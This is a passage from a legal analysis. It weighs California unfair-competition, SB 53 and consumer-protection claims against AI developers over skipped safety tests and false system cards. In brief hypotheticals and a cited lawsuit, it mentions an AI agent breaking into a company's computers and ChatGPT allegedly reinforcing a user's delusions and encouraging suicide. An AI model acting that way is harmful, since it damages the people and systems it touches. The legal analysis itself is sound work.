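He also has reasons to use the UCL whether or not OpenAI violated SB 53. SB 53's safety chapter lets him seek penalties but not an injunction, and the state's emergency services office had said in August that the attack didn't meet the threshold for a reportable incident. A nuisance claim avoids that dispute because it doesn't depend on SB 53's definitions. The act's findings also leave room for such a claim, because legislators wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

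#### If SB 53 is a predicate

If Bonta borrows SB 53, OpenAI could ask the judge to reject that part of the claim by arguing that SB 53's penalties are the only sanction for violating it. A ruling for Bonta would establish that an SB 53 violation can be an unlawful business practice under the UCL. Private plaintiffs would then be in a similar position to the plaintiff in *Stop Youth Addiction*, where the retailer conceded that prosecutors could borrow the tobacco law but lost its argument that private plaintiffs couldn't.

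A ruling against Attorney General Bonta would hurt private plaintiffs more than a ruling in his favor would help them. If he won, OpenAI could still distinguish private plaintiffs, because SB 53's penalty clause names only the Attorney General. If even he couldn't borrow SB 53 for a UCL claim, a subscriber would have very little chance.

#### If he seeks SB 53 penalties separately

A separate claim would reveal less about the UCL but could clarify what SB 53 requires. For example, a judge might have to decide whether a small departure from a framework is a violation, or which side should benefit when the framework is ambiguous. Private plaintiffs could cite an appellate ruling on those points in their own cases.

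A finding at trial that OpenAI broke its framework could help Hugging Face even more under either kind of claim. California courts sometimes prevent a defendant from contesting an issue again, even against a new plaintiff, if it has already fully litigated that issue and lost. Hugging Face might then have to prove only that the breach cost it money. A settlement would probably not have that effect, because companies usually settle without admitting anything.

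#### If he doesn't use SB 53 at all

A developer would cite the omission as a sign that Attorney General Bonta didn't think OpenAI had violated the act, or didn't think a violation could support a UCL claim. Neither inference is strong, because prosecutors leave out plausible claims for many reasons, including to keep a case simple, and Bonta may be able to amend his complaint after he gets more documents.

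Private plaintiffs could still benefit from evidence that becomes public at a trial. Internal logs and emails could show whether OpenAI followed its framework in the weeks before the attack, which a company like Hugging Face would need to know before filing a claim based on SB 53.

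## Would an "unfair" or "fraudulent" claim succeed where an "unlawful" claim fails?

A "fraudulent" claim could succeed even if a court ruled that private plaintiffs can't borrow SB 53, because the UCL already prohibited misleading customers before SB 53 existed. But it helps only people whom the developer misled. An "unfair" claim could cover more kinds of conduct, but California courts disagree about what "unfair" means, and a claim that rests only on SB 53's policies would probably fail along with the "unlawful" one.

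Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model's hacking ability before release. It then releases a model without running the tests and states in the system card that it completed them. A subscriber who read the card pays $20 a month to use the model.

### The "fraudulent" prong

In an ordinary fraud case, the plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant knew its statement was false or made it recklessly. The UCL test is whether "members of the public are likely to be deceived", which the California Supreme Court repeated in *Capito*. So the subscriber can show deception by proving that the tests never happened and that reasonable customers would take the card to mean they had, without proving that anyone at the company lied. A private plaintiff must also have relied on the statement and lost money.

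The framework itself can be the misleading statement. "We test every model before release" describes what the company does now, so it becomes false if the company stops testing. "We aim to test every model" is a weaker basis for a claim, as the cat food buyers found in *Barber*, and "safety is our priority" is too vague to disprove. A company's statement that it complied with SB 53 is partly a legal opinion, but it could still mislead people if the company knew a required test was missing.

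The statement doesn't have to appear in an advertisement. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a Californian sued Nike under the UCL over press releases and letters defending conditions at its overseas factories. The California Supreme Court held 4–3 that these were commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own operations to potential customers. A developer's blog post about its safety testing is quite similar.

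Statements a developer makes to reporters during a lawsuit may also be open to UCL claims. Elon Musk argued that the litigation privilege protected his publicity about a bid for OpenAI's assets, but a federal judge let OpenAI's UCL counterclaims proceed, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). The judge thought the publicity had too little to do with advocacy in court.

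Developers will often argue that the customer ignored their other statements. In a case about how much use its Claude subscriptions include, Anthropic told a federal judge that its plan terms were clear and that only "impermissible leaps" could lead a customer to misread them, according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026). A developer could also point to its public warnings that AI may be catastrophic, and argue that nobody could think its models were safe. That is a good answer to a claim that the company exaggerated its models' overall safety, but not to a claim that it falsely said it had run a test.

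In *Capito*, the California Supreme Court declined to say when a failure to disclose something counts as deception under the fraudulent prong. A subscriber who complains only that the system card didn't mention the missing tests therefore has a much less certain claim than one who can point to a false statement.

#### What SB 53's false-statement rule adds

SB 53 makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk unlawful whether or not it is likely to deceive the public. This matters for statements that ordinary customers never see, such as those in a technical report.

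The fraudulent prong is broader in one respect. Suppose the employee who wrote the system card reasonably believed a colleague's report that the tests had been run. SB 53's good-faith exception would probably cover the statement, but the card could still deceive customers, so the subscriber could sue under the fraudulent prong.

The developer would reply that legislators meant to protect honest mistakes, and that the UCL shouldn't undo their choice. But the exception, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, begins "This subdivision does not apply", so it limits SB 53's own ban and doesn't permit developers to mislead people. By contrast, the provision that the California Supreme Court treated as a safe harbor in *Cel-Tech* stated that cellular companies "shall be permitted" to sell phones below cost to match competitors' prices.

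#### Pleading deception without SB 53

Plaintiffs already accuse AI developers of deception without relying on SB 53. Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide in March 2025, before SB 53 existed. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, filed on his behalf, uses all three prongs:

- **Unlawful:** OpenAI violated the law against deliberately encouraging suicide.
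- **Unfair:** ChatGPT gave medical advice in a way that undermined the policy behind medical licensing.
- **Fraudulent:** OpenAI marketed the model as safe while knowing that its safety features routinely failed.

Lines bases his economic loss on the ChatGPT Plus fees he paid from at least May 2024 to June 2025. He wants a refund and an injunction, including quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Unlike the subscriber in the example, who can point to one sentence in one document, Lines doesn't identify in his UCL count a particular safety statement he read before subscribing. OpenAI may well challenge the count for lack of reliance. The Attorney General doesn't have that problem in his own suit over the company's safety claims.

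### The "unfair" prong

In *Cel-Tech*, the California Supreme Court called earlier definitions of "unfair" "too amorphous" and adopted a narrower one for suits between direct competitors. The plaintiff must show that the conduct threatens to violate antitrust law, offends its policy or spirit, or otherwise significantly harms competition. A developer that lost one contract to a rival that skipped its tests would probably lose an unfairness claim, because it would have shown harm to itself but not to competition generally. It could still sue under the unlawful and fraudulent prongs.

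The court left consumer cases out of that definition, and lower courts have disagreed about them ever since. Axelrad (2025), in *'Unfairness' in consumer protection cases*, sorts the decisions into three groups:

- **Balancing.** The judge asks whether the practice is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers", and weighs its usefulness against the harm to the victim.
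- **A declared policy.** The practice must offend a public policy that comes from a specific constitutional provision, statute or regulation. Courts adapted this test from *Cel-Tech*.
- **The federal test.** The injury must be substantial, benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it, and consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it. This comes from the law that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces.

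A California Court of Appeal chose the federal test in *Camacho v. Automobile Club* (2006). It thought requiring a declared policy didn't suit a law as broad as the UCL, according to The UCL Practitioner's *New UCL "unfair" prong decision* (2006). The California Attorney General (2024) asked the Supreme Court to adopt a balancing test in *Capito*, but the court again called the standard "unsettled" and didn't choose a test.

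#### Applying the tests to a skipped assessment

Under the balancing test, a plaintiff challenging only the developer's failure to run the tests, and not the false statement in the system card, could use the industry's own warnings to show how serious the possible harm is. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits suing five AI companies cite Anthropic's share-offering documents, in which the company said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But the judge would have to weigh the harm from one skipped test, and skipping it may have a tiny or unknown effect on the chance of a catastrophe.

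The federal test suits a subscriber better. Customers can't inspect a developer's laboratory, so they can't reasonably avoid the injury. The FTC has long treated a small harm to many people as substantial, which helps a subscriber who lost only $12. The developer would argue that skipping the tests got customers a useful model sooner.

In a case where an "unfair" claim over homeopathic products failed, the judge found no substantial injury, partly because customers were highly satisfied, according to *homeopathy claims weren't unfair in the absence of proven falsity* (2021). The claim also failed the balancing test because the ingredients were safe, regulators didn't require clinical trials, and scientists disagreed about whether the products worked. An AI developer could make similar arguments, citing satisfied users, the lack of testing standards in SB 53, and expert disagreement about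 catastrophic risk.

#### Do SB 53's findings supply a policy?

The California Legislature found that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This finding is too general to serve as a declared policy, because a judge applying it would have to decide how much care is enough, the kind of open-ended decision that worried the court in *Cel-Tech*.

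SB 53's specific duties are a better source of policy for an unfairness claim, but a plaintiff who can prove that the developer broke one would normally use the unlawful prong. The unfair prong is more useful when a developer obeys SB 53 but defeats its purpose, for example by deleting the hacking tests from its framework the day before a release.

In principle, that could be unfair even if it is lawful, because SB 53 doesn't affirmatively permit it. *Capito* makes this argument harder, because the California Supreme Court held there that disclosure laws are relevant to whether a business acted unfairly, even if they don't create a safe harbor. Axelrad expects that holding to apply under any test the court eventually adopts, and sees the decision as a step toward "reining in" the unfair prong.

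The plaintiff could answer that *Capito* involved two conflicting goals. Legislators wanted hospitals to publish prices, but they also wanted patients to get emergency care without worrying about the cost. Warnings in the emergency room might have driven some patients away. Deleting a test the night before a release serves no comparable purpose.

### Is this the same claim under another name?

If a court barred private plaintiffs from borrowing SB 53, a developer would argue that plaintiffs shouldn't be able to relabel the same case as a fraudulent or unfair claim. Under *Zhang*, that objection should defeat a claim that depends entirely on SB 53, but not one with an independent legal basis. A simple test is whether the plaintiff would still have a claim if SB 53 had never passed.

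A suit over a missing transparency report would probably fail this test, because no other law generally requires one. A suit over confidential summaries that a developer never sent to the state would probably fail too. A suit over the false system card would pass easily, because the subscriber could have sued over it in 2020.

The developer would object that a plaintiff could recast almost any breach of a framework as false advertising, since every framework contains promises. The insurer in *Zhang* made essentially this argument, saying that every insurer at least implies it will pay what it owes. The California Supreme Court let the false advertising claim proceed anyway. There is perhaps a 90% chance that a bar on borrowing SB 53 would leave the subscriber's "fraudulent" claim intact.

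An unfair claim is more vulnerable. Judge Koh let the Yahoo plaintiffs base an unfair claim on the policy behind the Online Privacy Protection Act after dismissing their direct claim under it, but no court in that case had barred UCL claims based on the act. *Zhang* describes the bar as covering any UCL claim based on the insurance statute's prohibitions, not just those under the unlawful prong. So a plaintiff should look for a policy outside SB 53.

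If an AI agent entered a company's systems, the company might base an "unlawful" claim on California's computer crime law. The developer could argue that it didn't violate that law because none of its people knowingly broke into anything. If that argument defeated the claim, the company could still bring an "unfair" claim, arguing that releasing agents that enter other people's computers offends the policy behind the law. Lines's use of medical licensing rules is similar.

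### The Consumers Legal Remedies Act

The Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA) bans a list of deceptive practices and, unlike the UCL, allows damages. The list includes claiming that goods or services have characteristics or benefits they lack, which could cover a false claim that a model went through safety testing.

The act covers far fewer people than the UCL. It applies to consumer sales and leases of goods or services (Steptoe, *2023 Annual Overview of California's Unfair Competition Law*, 2023), and a consumer is an individual who buys for personal, family or household purposes. That excludes companies attacked by AI agents and businesses that buy access to a model for work. It probably also excludes people who use only the free version. Some federal trial judges have held that software is neither a good nor a service, though an online chatbot looks more like a service than a downloaded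 program does.

Before seeking damages, a consumer must give the developer written notice and 30 days to correct the problem. The developer can avoid damages by proving that it made an honest error despite reasonable precautions and provided an appropriate remedy. If the consumer wins, the court must award attorney's fees, which makes small claims more practical than under the UCL.

A CLRA violation can also support an "unlawful" claim under the UCL, so the subscriber could still have an "unlawful" claim even if SB 53 were unavailable as a predicate.

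### The false system card under each claim

| Claim | What the subscriber must prove | Main relief | Available if plaintiffs can't borrow SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful: breaking the framework | The developer firmly promised the tests and didn't run them | An order to run the tests, and a partial refund | No |
| Unlawful: SB 53's ban on false statements | The statement was materially false, and the good-faith exception doesn't apply | A correction, and a partial refund | No |
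| Fraudulent | The statement was likely to deceive the public | A correction, and a partial refund | Yes |
| Unfair | The conduct fails whichever test the court uses | An order to stop the practice, and a partial refund | Only with a basis outside SB 53 |
| CLRA | The developer misrepresented the service, and the subscriber suffered some damage | Damages, possibly punitive damages, a correction and attorney's fees | Yes |

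The subscriber would have to prove reliance on the card for each of these claims. To get a refund under the UCL, the subscriber would also have to prove a drop in the chatbot's value. A public prosecutor could bring any of the UCL claims without having relied on the card.

The subscriber is most likely to succeed with a "fraudulent" claim, but it would do much less for safety than a claim based on the framework. A court that finds the system card misleading can order the developer to correct it. The developer could comply by admitting it never ran the tests, and then keep selling the model without running them.

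A company that the model later hacks probably never read the system card, so it can't use the fraudulent prong. It also can't sue under the CLRA, because it isn't a consumer. If a court barred it from basing an unlawful-prong claim on SB 53, it would lose the UCL claim that best fits its situation and would have to rely on the unfair prong or sue for negligence.
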